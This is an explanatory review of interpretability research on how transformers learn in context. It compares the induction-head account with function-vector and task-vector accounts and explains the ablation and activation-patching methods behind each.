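# Do a few circuits explain in-context learning in transformers, or do many mechanisms contribute?

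## In-context learning and what it would take to explain it

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's use of material in its prompt to predict better, or to do a new task, while its weights stay fixed. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give an example with invented labels. Their prompt has a dozen lines like these, and the last line stops at the arrow:

```
A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo
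The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar
...
I would not go back to that place ->
```

The model answers `bar`. Nothing in its training tied `bar` to complaints, and swapping the two labels throughout the prompt would make `foo` the right answer without changing the weights. The network must therefore connect each label to its kind of sentence during a single forward pass, or one run of the prompt through the network. An explanation would have to show where the network represents that some of these sentences are complaints, how it links each label to its kind of sentence, and how it predicts the right label after the last arrow.

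Researchers disagree about how transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, learn in context. Some attribute it to a single small mechanism, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Others attribute it to heads that encode the task as a whole, a learning algorithm that runs inside the network, or several mechanisms that each contribute.

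Models have to learn more from some prompts than from others. In another of Gao and Gao's prompts, even the sentences are nonsense: "kludom trolom blidom" goes with `quil`, "tratak grodak gridak" goes with `zorp`, and only the word endings separate the two classes. The model has to get the whole rule from the prompt. By contrast, *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci" and stops after "goodbye". A model trained on a lot of French has already learned the answer, and the examples only have to indicate which of its skills to use. Lampinen and colleagues also point to cases where models do a task well even though the answers in the examples are random, which makes sense if the examples mostly serve as a cue. An explanation of how models handle the `quil` prompt might well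 not explain how they handle the French one.

### Two measurements under one name

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish two conceptions of ICL in the literature. One, from Brown and colleagues' work on GPT-3, concerns particular tasks. It is usually measured by few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers a new query correctly after a few input-output examples in the prompt. For instance, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) put ten example pairs and one query in each prompt, ran 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, and counted the correct answers.

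The other conception, from Kaplan and colleagues, involves no tasks at all. It starts from the loss, which is the model's penalty on each token (a word or piece of a word) of ordinary text. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that in fact came next, the loss is $-\ln p$. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and certainty costs nothing. Loss tends to fall along a text, because later tokens have more text before them to draw on. The token-loss difference puts a number on this:

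$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens over many texts. If a hypothetical model averages 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, its token-loss difference is 0.4 nats. The typical probability it assigns to the correct token rises from about 5 percent to about 7.4 percent, a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or roughly 1.5.

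In earlier work, Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order and called the result the "in-context learning score", so the same model would score −0.4, and a lower score would be better. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and proposed the new name, because the old one was easily confused with few-shot performance. Olsson and colleagues admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. They used contexts of 512 tokens, so the 500th token is near the end, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear.

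Token-loss difference doesn't require anyone to choose tasks, but it combines everything that makes late tokens easier to predict, such as a recurring surname, a stock phrase or a settled topic. A model could do well on it by repeating names and still fail the `foo`/`bar` prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling parts of a model affected the two measures differently, so a claim to have found "the mechanism of in-context learning" means little unless we know which measure was used.

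The term can be used much more broadly. Lampinen and colleagues count as ICL any case in which context non-trivially reduces loss on what comes later. More exactly, they ask whether the best possible predictor with access to the whole history would beat the best possible predictor that sees only the current item and its position in the sequence. This definition includes following an instruction, answering better after a preamble about a masterful French translator, and continuing a time series with a trend and a seasonal swing. It also includes working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big. The simplest case is memory, where a model sees a pattern once and reproduces it after a delay.

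If in-context learning is defined this broadly, it would be surprising if one mechanism explained all of it, and Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that different mechanisms interfere with one another. But this answer depends on the broad definition. People who argue for a single mechanism mostly have in mind few-shot tasks or the fall in loss over the context, and whether one mechanism explains those is still an open question.

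### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the other parts communicate through it. Each layer has two steps, attention and then an MLP, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (leaving out some rescaling) as

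$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through the layer, once attention has made its addition.

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. For example, if three positions score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Because the weights always add up to one, some positions receive weight even when no key matches the query.

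The head also computes a value vector at each position. It averages these vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies. Two heads can read from the same word and copy different information.

The induction head illustrates both halves. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to the first "sat", because the token before it was "cat", and copies "sat" forward as a prediction. An earlier head must already have written into each position which token came just before it, so the procedure needs two attention layers in sequence. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

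The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward block that comes after attention. It transforms each position separately, so it cannot fetch information from elsewhere in the prompt. Barez and colleagues say it typically transforms features and retrieves facts. Much of the cleanest evidence on induction heads comes from small models without MLPs, so it may not apply to large models, which have them.

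After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those into probabilities. When there are only two possible labels, researchers often report a margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. A margin of 0 means the two labels are equally likely, and a margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other. Gao and Gao report an average margin of 0.68 nats, or odds of about two to one, for one 4-billion-parameter model on prompts with twelve examples. The margin can change even when accuracy doesn't. If an intervention reduces it from 2 nats to 0.5, the model has lost most of its preference for the correct label but still chooses it, so accuracy stays the same.

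A circuit is a set of these components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it form a very small circuit.

### Removing parts and swapping them

A head's attention weights show where it reads from, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. Researchers test this by intervening on the model. One such intervention, ablation, replaces a component's contribution with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

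Take a made-up head that pushes towards `bar` by 5 nats on prompts whose right answer is `bar`, and by 3 nats on prompts whose right answer is `foo`. The rest of the model pushes towards `foo` by a constant 4. On a `bar` prompt the margin is 5 − 4 = 1, and the model gets it right. There are three common ways to ablate the head on that prompt:

- Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0. The margin drops to −4.
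- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average over both kinds of prompt, which is 4. The margin drops to 0.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some other prompt. If that happens to be a `foo` prompt, the value is 3 and the margin drops to −1. If it is another `bar` prompt, nothing changes.

The head's measured effect is 5 nats, 1 nat or 2 nats, depending on the method. Zero ablation gives the largest figure because it also removes the constant part of the head's output. The rest of the model depends on that part, though it carries no information about the right answer. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the prompts and remove what varies (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). Mean ablation inserts one average value, while resampling tries many values and averages their effects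 (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). In the example, mean ablation leaves every prompt at zero, while with random resampling the model gets half the prompts right and half wrong.

The studies in this dispute used different ablation methods. Olsson and colleagues used zero ablation, according to Miller and colleagues, whereas Yin and Steinhardt mainly used mean ablation, as did Gao and Gao. Yin and Steinhardt checked other methods and say that their findings hold up. Miller and colleagues found that the scores of whole circuits also change with such choices.

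Activation patching is more selective. It takes an internal value from the model's run on one prompt and inserts it into the run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with factual recall. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace the same MLP's output with the saved one, and measure how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every MLP shows which of them carry the identity of the landmark. Anything the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that a place name should come next, doesn't affect the comparison. If the first prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same procedure would have located the language instead.

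For ICL, the two prompts might differ only in the final sentence, which is a complaint in one and a compliment in the other. Suppose the model's preference for `bar` over `foo` is +1 nat in the first and −1 in the second. If replacing one head's output in the first run with its output from the second lowers the preference to +0.2, that head accounts for 0.8 of the 2 nats, or 40 percent of the difference.

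The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting values from a spoiled prompt into a good run tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting good values into a spoiled run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show how the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, spoiling one has no effect, so anyone who spoils heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Restoring either head in a spoiled run would bring the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, spoiling either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

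Researchers have found backup heads in real models that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from *The Hydra Effect* that this compensation restores about 70 percent of the lost contribution. So if removing one head has little effect, that is weak evidence that the head does nothing.

### How many algorithms, and how many components

People often conflate two questions when they ask whether a few circuits explain ICL. The first is how many different algorithms are at work, and the second is how many components carry out each one. An algorithm here is a procedure that could be written down as steps, such as matching one item and copying another.

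The number of components involved and the number of algorithms they run can vary independently. If ten heads each add a tenth of a nat by the same match-and-copy procedure, they are running one algorithm, but someone who ablates them one by one will see ten tiny effects and may report that the ability is spread over many mechanisms. A small network can also run several algorithms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers with only two attention blocks and two MLPs to predict sequences of states, each sequence following its own random rule for which state comes after which. They found four different strategies, each running on its own sparse circuit.

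| | Few components for each algorithm | Many components for each algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **One algorithm** | Olsson and colleagues: induction heads may account for most ICL in models of any size. | Gao and Gao: one lookup procedure, with about ninety heads doing the reading and none of them necessary alone. |
| **Several algorithms** | Gibson and colleagues: four strategies, each with its own sparse circuit. | None of the main positions claims this outright, though ICL in the wide sense of Lampinen and colleagues leaves room for it. |

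Two more positions do not fit neatly into one cell. According to work on function vectors, certain heads produce a compact code for the task, and adding this code to a prompt without useful examples makes the model do the task anyway. Taken alone, this account belongs in the top left cell, but Yin and Steinhardt compare these heads with induction heads and treat them as two distinct mechanisms, which moves it down a row. According to the other position, the model in effect fits a small model to the examples or performs Bayesian inference over possible tasks. This describes the algorithm but leaves open how many components carry it out.

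The line between the columns is also blurry. Yin and Steinhardt count the highest-scoring 2 percent of heads as the "top" heads of each type, which is about twenty in a model with 1,024 heads. That is far fewer than ninety, but still more than a handful. A better test than the number of heads is whether single heads are necessary or whether the heads form a population, meaning that many heads together do the same job and none is indispensable.

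The studies in the table also examined very different things, so all three could be right about what they studied. Olsson and colleagues looked at falling loss in 34 transformers, though they say their causal evidence is strong only for the small ones. Gibson and colleagues used toy networks and sequences of ten possible states. Gao and Gao used pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and sentences with mostly two classes of label.

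Which row a position belongs in also depends on how finely one divides algorithms. Gao and Gao write that their reading heads are in effect induction heads that match on the class of a sentence instead of on a literal word. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing whether they copy repeated random tokens, but their hypothesis also covers a looser version, in which the earlier pattern only has to resemble the current one. If the looser version counts as the same algorithm, Gao and Gao's result supports the induction-head view and corrects it on the number of heads; otherwise, they have found a different algorithm.

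## The case that induction heads are the main mechanism

The claim that induction heads do most of the work of in-context learning grew out of a circuit of two attention heads. Elhage and colleagues traced it through the weights of a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A short sequence that makes no sense is enough to follow it:

```
plum boat sock plum
```

If the sequence is repeating, the next word is `boat`. Suppose that each word is one token.

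In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that word's identity forward. The residual stream at `boat` then holds the word `boat` and a record that `plum` came before it. At `sock`, it holds `sock` and a record that `boat` came before it. These records occupy a separate part of the residual stream, so they don't interfere with the words.

In the second layer, the induction head at the final `plum` forms its query from the word `plum` and its keys from the records. The only record of `plum` is at `boat`, so that position gets a high score. If it scores 6 and the other three positions score 0, softmax gives it more than 99 percent of the weight. The value vector at that position depends on the word `boat` itself, and the head copies the word by raising the logit for `boat`.

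Roughly, the score that the induction head at position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx t_i^{\top}\, W\, t_{j-1}$$

where $t_i$ stands for the token at position $i$, and $W$ is a matrix, built from the weights of both heads, that gives high values when the two tokens are the same. The whole trick is in the $j-1$. The head compares the current token with the one before position $j$, and then copies the one at $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output feeds the second head's keys. If no earlier token matches, the induction head attends to a start marker at the beginning of the text and adds next to nothing.

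Two attention heads can be enough for a small few-shot task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer model, with one head per layer, that learned to look up a query item's label among earlier item-label pairs. MLPs were neither necessary nor useful. One-layer models can't form this circuit. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying tokens, but they couldn't select a token based on what came before it.

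Elhage and colleagues checked their account in two ways. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so it could not rely on knowing which words usually go together, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the heads' matrices. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves, or copies them, tends to have positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both matching and copying.

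Even in a two-layer model, though, the simple account is incomplete. Elhage and colleagues later found that a software bug had hidden another input to two of the induction heads, which comes from a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test on similar models. His team replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the loss from ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65 percent. Letting the rule match two-token prefixes as well recovered another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unaccounted for.

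More than one circuit can carry out an induction head's match-and-copy procedure. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second circuit in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

### How to find an induction head in a large model

Reading the weights this way is very hard in models with MLPs and many layers, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

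Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the attention part as a formula. The prompt is a list of $N$ tokens followed by the same list again, so the $k$th token of the second copy stands at position $N+k$. If $a_{i,j}$ is the attention that a head pays from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

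In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, the second A has $k=1$ and is at position 6, and the formula counts its attention to position 2, which is the first B. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. Bajaj and colleagues used a list of 1,000 tokens. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and computed a separate copying score that ranges from −1 to 1.

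The copying score matters because some heads match prefixes but don't copy. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, found that a probe for prefix matching alone performed worse than one that also included copying.

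This behavioural definition is easy to confuse with the circuit. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay that draws on six months of interpretability work at Redwood Research, warns that a head in layer 28 of a large model can pass the random-token test without anyone knowing how it works. Random tokens also remove everything else a head could respond to, so a head that does complicated processing on real text might fall back on induction during the test. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that some heads in GPT-2 small depend heavily on distant context but get low induction scores.

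*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scored heads on random sequences and on well-formed prompts and got similar distributions. Strong prefix matchers therefore seem to keep matching prefixes on ordinary input, though this comparison doesn't show whether they also do other things there.

### From two heads to most of in-context learning

Going well beyond the two-layer circuit, Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads, or very similar circuits, account for the *majority* of in-context learning in large transformers. By in-context learning, they mean the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in the context. They offer six arguments and rate each one. The table gives their ratings for the "majority" claim.

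| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and ICL appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces ICL | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
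| Some induction heads also match loosely | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism could generalise | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
| Small and large models look alike | No rating | No rating | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong and causal in small models, both attention-only and with MLPs, and as medium in large models.

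The first argument is that induction heads appear at the same time as in-context learning improves. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the token-loss difference, a measure of in-context learning, rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The training loss also has a visible bump there, even though it averages over many tokens. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

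Olsson and colleagues also examined which tokens the models got better at predicting. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, predictions of the last piece of "Dursleys" improved sharply because the name had appeared earlier. But the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This mistake is good evidence for new induction heads, which would repeat the earlier pattern, because a general improvement in English would not explain it.

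Still, the shared timing doesn't prove that induction heads cause in-context learning. More than 75 percent of the final token-loss difference forms in this window, but Olsson and colleagues point out that models may be learning in general to combine heads across layers at that time, in which case induction heads would be one of several results. The timing is also less precise for the large models, for which they had only 14 or 15 snapshots across training, compared with 200 for the small ones.

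Their second argument tries to get past this by changing the architecture. They modified the keys so that each one could include some of the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. These "smeared" keys give a head information about what came before a token without requiring an earlier layer, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. If induction heads drive the rise in in-context learning, this change should make the rise appear in one-layer models and might make it come sooner in two-layer models, and it did both. If induction heads were only one of several large contributors, part of the rise might have come early and the rest at the usual time.

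The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but smeared keys, which mix each token's key with the previous token's, would help any mechanism that depends on knowing what preceded a token. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, and they allow that larger models may add other mechanisms.

The third and strongest argument comes from removing heads. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the small models, more than 50,000 removals in all, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. They ran the intact model and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, using the saved patterns instead of computing new ones. This measures what a head contributes through copying, but not how much it helps later heads find where to attend. In attention-only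 models, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training.

Oddly, removing most of the non-induction heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues think this is because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so the context makes a bigger difference when the general knowledge is damaged.

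The same experiment is harder to interpret in models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions roughly add up, so removing one head shows how much it contributes. With MLPs, another head may make up for the loss, or removing an unimportant head might shift an MLP's input enough to disrupt it. The results were also messier. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head had the opposite of the expected effect, and Olsson and colleagues can't explain why. They call the evidence for models with MLPs "only suggestive", which is slightly more cautious than the "medium, causal" in their table.

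Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from the large models. The computation needed for a full set of removals grows as model size to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about twenty-one times as much. For large models, the argument therefore has to rest on their similarity to smaller ones. From 13 million to 13 billion parameters, the models show the same window in training, the same bump in the loss curve, and similar amounts of in-context learning before and after. Olsson and colleagues ask why, if a different mechanism took over at some size, there is no sign of it in these measurements.

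"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that large models, which have more heads, have room for other kinds of combined heads. These could form in the same window of training as induction heads and together matter more than induction heads do. The token-loss difference is also about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models do predict better, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, before the measure starts. Nobody would expect a two-layer model to translate from examples as well as the 13-billion-parameter model, so the score is a poor guide to that kind of ability, and what explains the score might not explain the ability.

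### Removing induction heads from pretrained models

Later researchers have done some of the missing removals. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of how well pretrained models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters could predict synthetic token sequences from the prompt. Setting the output of all the induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest much worse, though still above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. So induction heads are necessary in models with MLPs too, at least for sequences where prior knowledge of language helps little.

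Bajaj and colleagues tested recall in four larger models, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The prompt was a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. On average over 5,000 shuffles, five of the eight versions gave their highest probability to the word that had come next in the list. People who recall a list favour a word's neighbours on both sides, but in these models the preference was almost entirely for the next word.

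The preference was weak, though. Base Gemma gave the next word a probability of 7 percent, and base Qwen less than 0.2 percent. One earlier occurrence in a random list evidently doesn't lead these models to assign a high probability to the list repeating.

Removing heads with high induction scores reduced the preference further. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the next word's probability was 0.02 percent after Bajaj and colleagues removed 100 such heads and 0.6 percent after they removed 100 random ones. In every version but one, removing random heads made the preference stronger, so other heads may normally weaken it. Removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number across all layers.

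They then turned recall into a few-shot task. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and ended with a new list for the model to reproduce. Llama and Qwen learned this almost perfectly, but the other two didn't learn it reliably. The instruction-tuned Llama predicted the correct next letter with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

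Two details weaken this seemingly strong support. First, removing 100 random heads did about as much damage as removing 100 targeted heads in most of the versions, and more in the instruction-tuned Qwen. Second, most heads within a model had similar induction scores, with averages between 0.26 and 0.54, whereas Olsson and colleagues had described a subset that clearly stood out. If nearly every head scores moderately well, the top fifty are less distinct from the rest.

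Copying a list is also the task that should suit induction heads best. Bajaj and colleagues cite Crosbie and Shutova (2024), who removed heads on a wider range of few-shot tasks and found that induction heads mattered much more than randomly chosen heads.

### Choosing among matches, and matching by meaning

Ordinary text seldom contains a single clean match for the current token. An article might follow "New" with "York" in one place and "Jersey" in another, and matching only the current token doesn't determine which one a head should copy. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied how five induction heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen handle multiple matches. They repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third spread its attention over all of them.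 Scrambling the words of the third repetition made two of the heads almost stop attending to it.

Saanum and Schulz also made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times in mixed order. All three contained the same words, so matching a single word couldn't tell them apart. One head first attended to all versions equally but, after the first three phrases, attended mainly to earlier copies of the right one. They only observed attention and removed nothing, so their results can't show how much the model's predictions depend on where the heads attend. They conclude that the vectors the heads read must already contain information from earlier layers that distinguishes one context from another.

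The simplest way to get such selectivity is to match a longer prefix. If the first-layer head looks back two tokens, the induction head can complete [X][A][B] … [X][A] with [B] and ignore places where [A] followed a token other than [X]. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that when attention is soft, partial matches get some weight, so the circuit can blend evidence from shorter and longer prefixes, much as older statistical language models did.

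Some induction heads also match words by meaning. Olsson and colleagues found three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test and also have a recognisable function on structured text. One copies names and phrases. Another helps with translation. When a sentence appears in English and then in French and German, this head attends to the earlier word that corresponds to the one coming next, even where the word order differs. The translation head scores 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens, but only 0.20 for copying.

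The third head is the most relevant to few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and each of the four combinations has its own number. From the colon of a new line, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, compared with about 25 percent if attention had been spread evenly. It often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to the wrong category. A model has to do something similar to label complaints `bar`, and the same head also copies random tokens.

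Three hand-picked heads are not enough to show that most in-context learning works this way, and Olsson and colleagues claim only that these examples make it plausible. They are unsure why the same heads do both literal copying and more abstract matching. The heads may run one general procedure, with literal copying as its simplest case, just as copying English is a trivial case of translating it. Or they may copy literally when they read word identities straight from the input, and match more abstractly when they read what earlier layers have added. If an earlier layer represents "temple" and its French equivalent by similar vectors, a head that matches similar vectors will match the two words in the same way it matches identical ones.

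*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) later looked for heads of this kind in InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads. Saanum and Schulz cite it as evidence that induction can capture relations of meaning between words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues report separate heads that copy whole words and their meanings.

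Put as strongly as possible, then, the position is that most in-context learning is match-and-copy at some level of abstraction. Olsson and colleagues write the general rule as

$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$ in some internal representation. In effect the model uses its context as a set of worked cases, finds the nearest one and continues in the same way. Such a procedure gets better with more cases to choose from, which would explain why loss falls as the context grows. A survey by Barez and colleagues still takes a similar view of larger models: the mechanism gets more complex, but the core principle of retrieving tokens from earlier matches stays the same.

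The rule fits the `foo`/`bar` prompt well, because the correct label is there to copy. It fits less easily when the prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and stops after "goodbye", because the answer, "au revoir", appears nowhere in the context. A head could match "goodbye" with the earlier English words and copy something like "a French word goes here", but later layers would then have to find the right word. Olsson and colleagues suspect that their translation head does something similar, as it doesn't always raise the logit of the correct word directly. One can still call this induction, but the hypothesis becomes harder to test as the required resemblance gets looser. Much of the computation also then happens outside the induction head, in the layers that determine what counts as similar and those that turn the copied information into an answer.

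## The case for heads that encode the task

A prompt about capital cities poses the same problem for copying as the unfinished French one:

```
France: Paris
Japan: Tokyo
Egypt:
```

The answer, "Cairo", again doesn't appear in the prompt, and an induction head at the last colon can only copy "Paris" or "Tokyo". Looser matching doesn't help, because a head that matches Egypt to the most similar country in the prompt would still copy that country's capital. At best, copying makes capital cities in general more likely.

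The model's weights already store many facts about Egypt, so the examples only have to indicate which one to retrieve. Suppose some heads attend to the examples and write a vector at the last position that represents "name the capital". Later layers could combine this vector with "Egypt", or equally well with "Peru". Tasks like this are called abstractive because the model has to supply the answer, whereas in extractive tasks the answer appears in the prompt.

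Two groups independently reported such vectors in 2023. One group also traced its vectors to a small set of attention heads, which turned the idea into a claim about circuits.

### How to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a crude test. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many prompts that asked for antonyms, and added the average to a prompt with one word and no examples. With the average from layer 12, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time. So the residual stream does encode the task, but it also contains the output of every earlier component. To find out which heads matter, they used a longer procedure:

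1. Take 100 prompts for one task, each with ten examples, that the model answers correctly. For each head, average its output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Spoil some prompts by shuffling the answers, so that France might go with Tokyo. The words stay the same, but the relation between them is gone.
3. Run the model on a spoiled prompt, and replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
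4. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
5. Repeat this for every head over 25 spoiled prompts per task and, for GPT-J, 18 tasks. The average rise is the head's FV score.
6. Take the heads with the highest scores and add up their averages for one task. The sum is the function vector (FV) for that task.
7. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt.

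In symbols, the score of head $h$ is

$$\text{FV score}(h)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_t}\Big[P\big(y\mid\tilde p,\;a_h:=\bar a_h^{\,t}\big)-P\big(y\mid\tilde p\big)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks, $\tilde P_t$ the spoiled prompts for task $t$, $y$ the correct answer, $a_h$ the head's output, and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ its average on good prompts. If a spoiled prompt gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.20 and restoring one head raises this to 0.26, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The function vector is then

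$$v_t=\sum_{h\in A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

with $A$ the set of top heads. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, because adding more made little difference on most tasks, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. That is about 2 percent in both models.

This experiment uses activation patching to restore performance, so it doesn't show that the model needs these heads. Yin and Steinhardt later tested whether it does by removing heads, and found that few-shot accuracy depends more on FV heads than on induction heads.

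The top ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", as an induction head at the last colon would. But Todd and colleagues found that some of the ten don't show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens, so FV heads and induction heads overlap only partly. Yin and Steinhardt found that some FV heads were induction heads earlier in training.

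### A vector that triggers the task

Function vectors often let a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues added them about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. On 34 further tasks, the two models reached 46.1 and 74.2 percent. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so on the six main tasks, GPT-J with the vector answers a little over half of the queries it can answer with examples.

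The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the opening "A couple years ago I visited Mongolia, and I was", GPT-J normally continues by describing how different the country is. With the country-to-capital vector added, it continues "in Ulaanbaatar".

The other group took the whole residual stream at one position instead of the outputs of particular heads. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The last arrow can attend to "Corn", so its residual stream might contain information about corn as well as the task. To prevent this, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the arrow's residual stream at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's residual stream at that layer with the saved one.

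Over 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the models had with examples. Without examples or a task vector, they reached only 10 to 20 percent. Hendel and colleagues summarise the result as

$$T([S,x]) = f\big(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S)\big)$$

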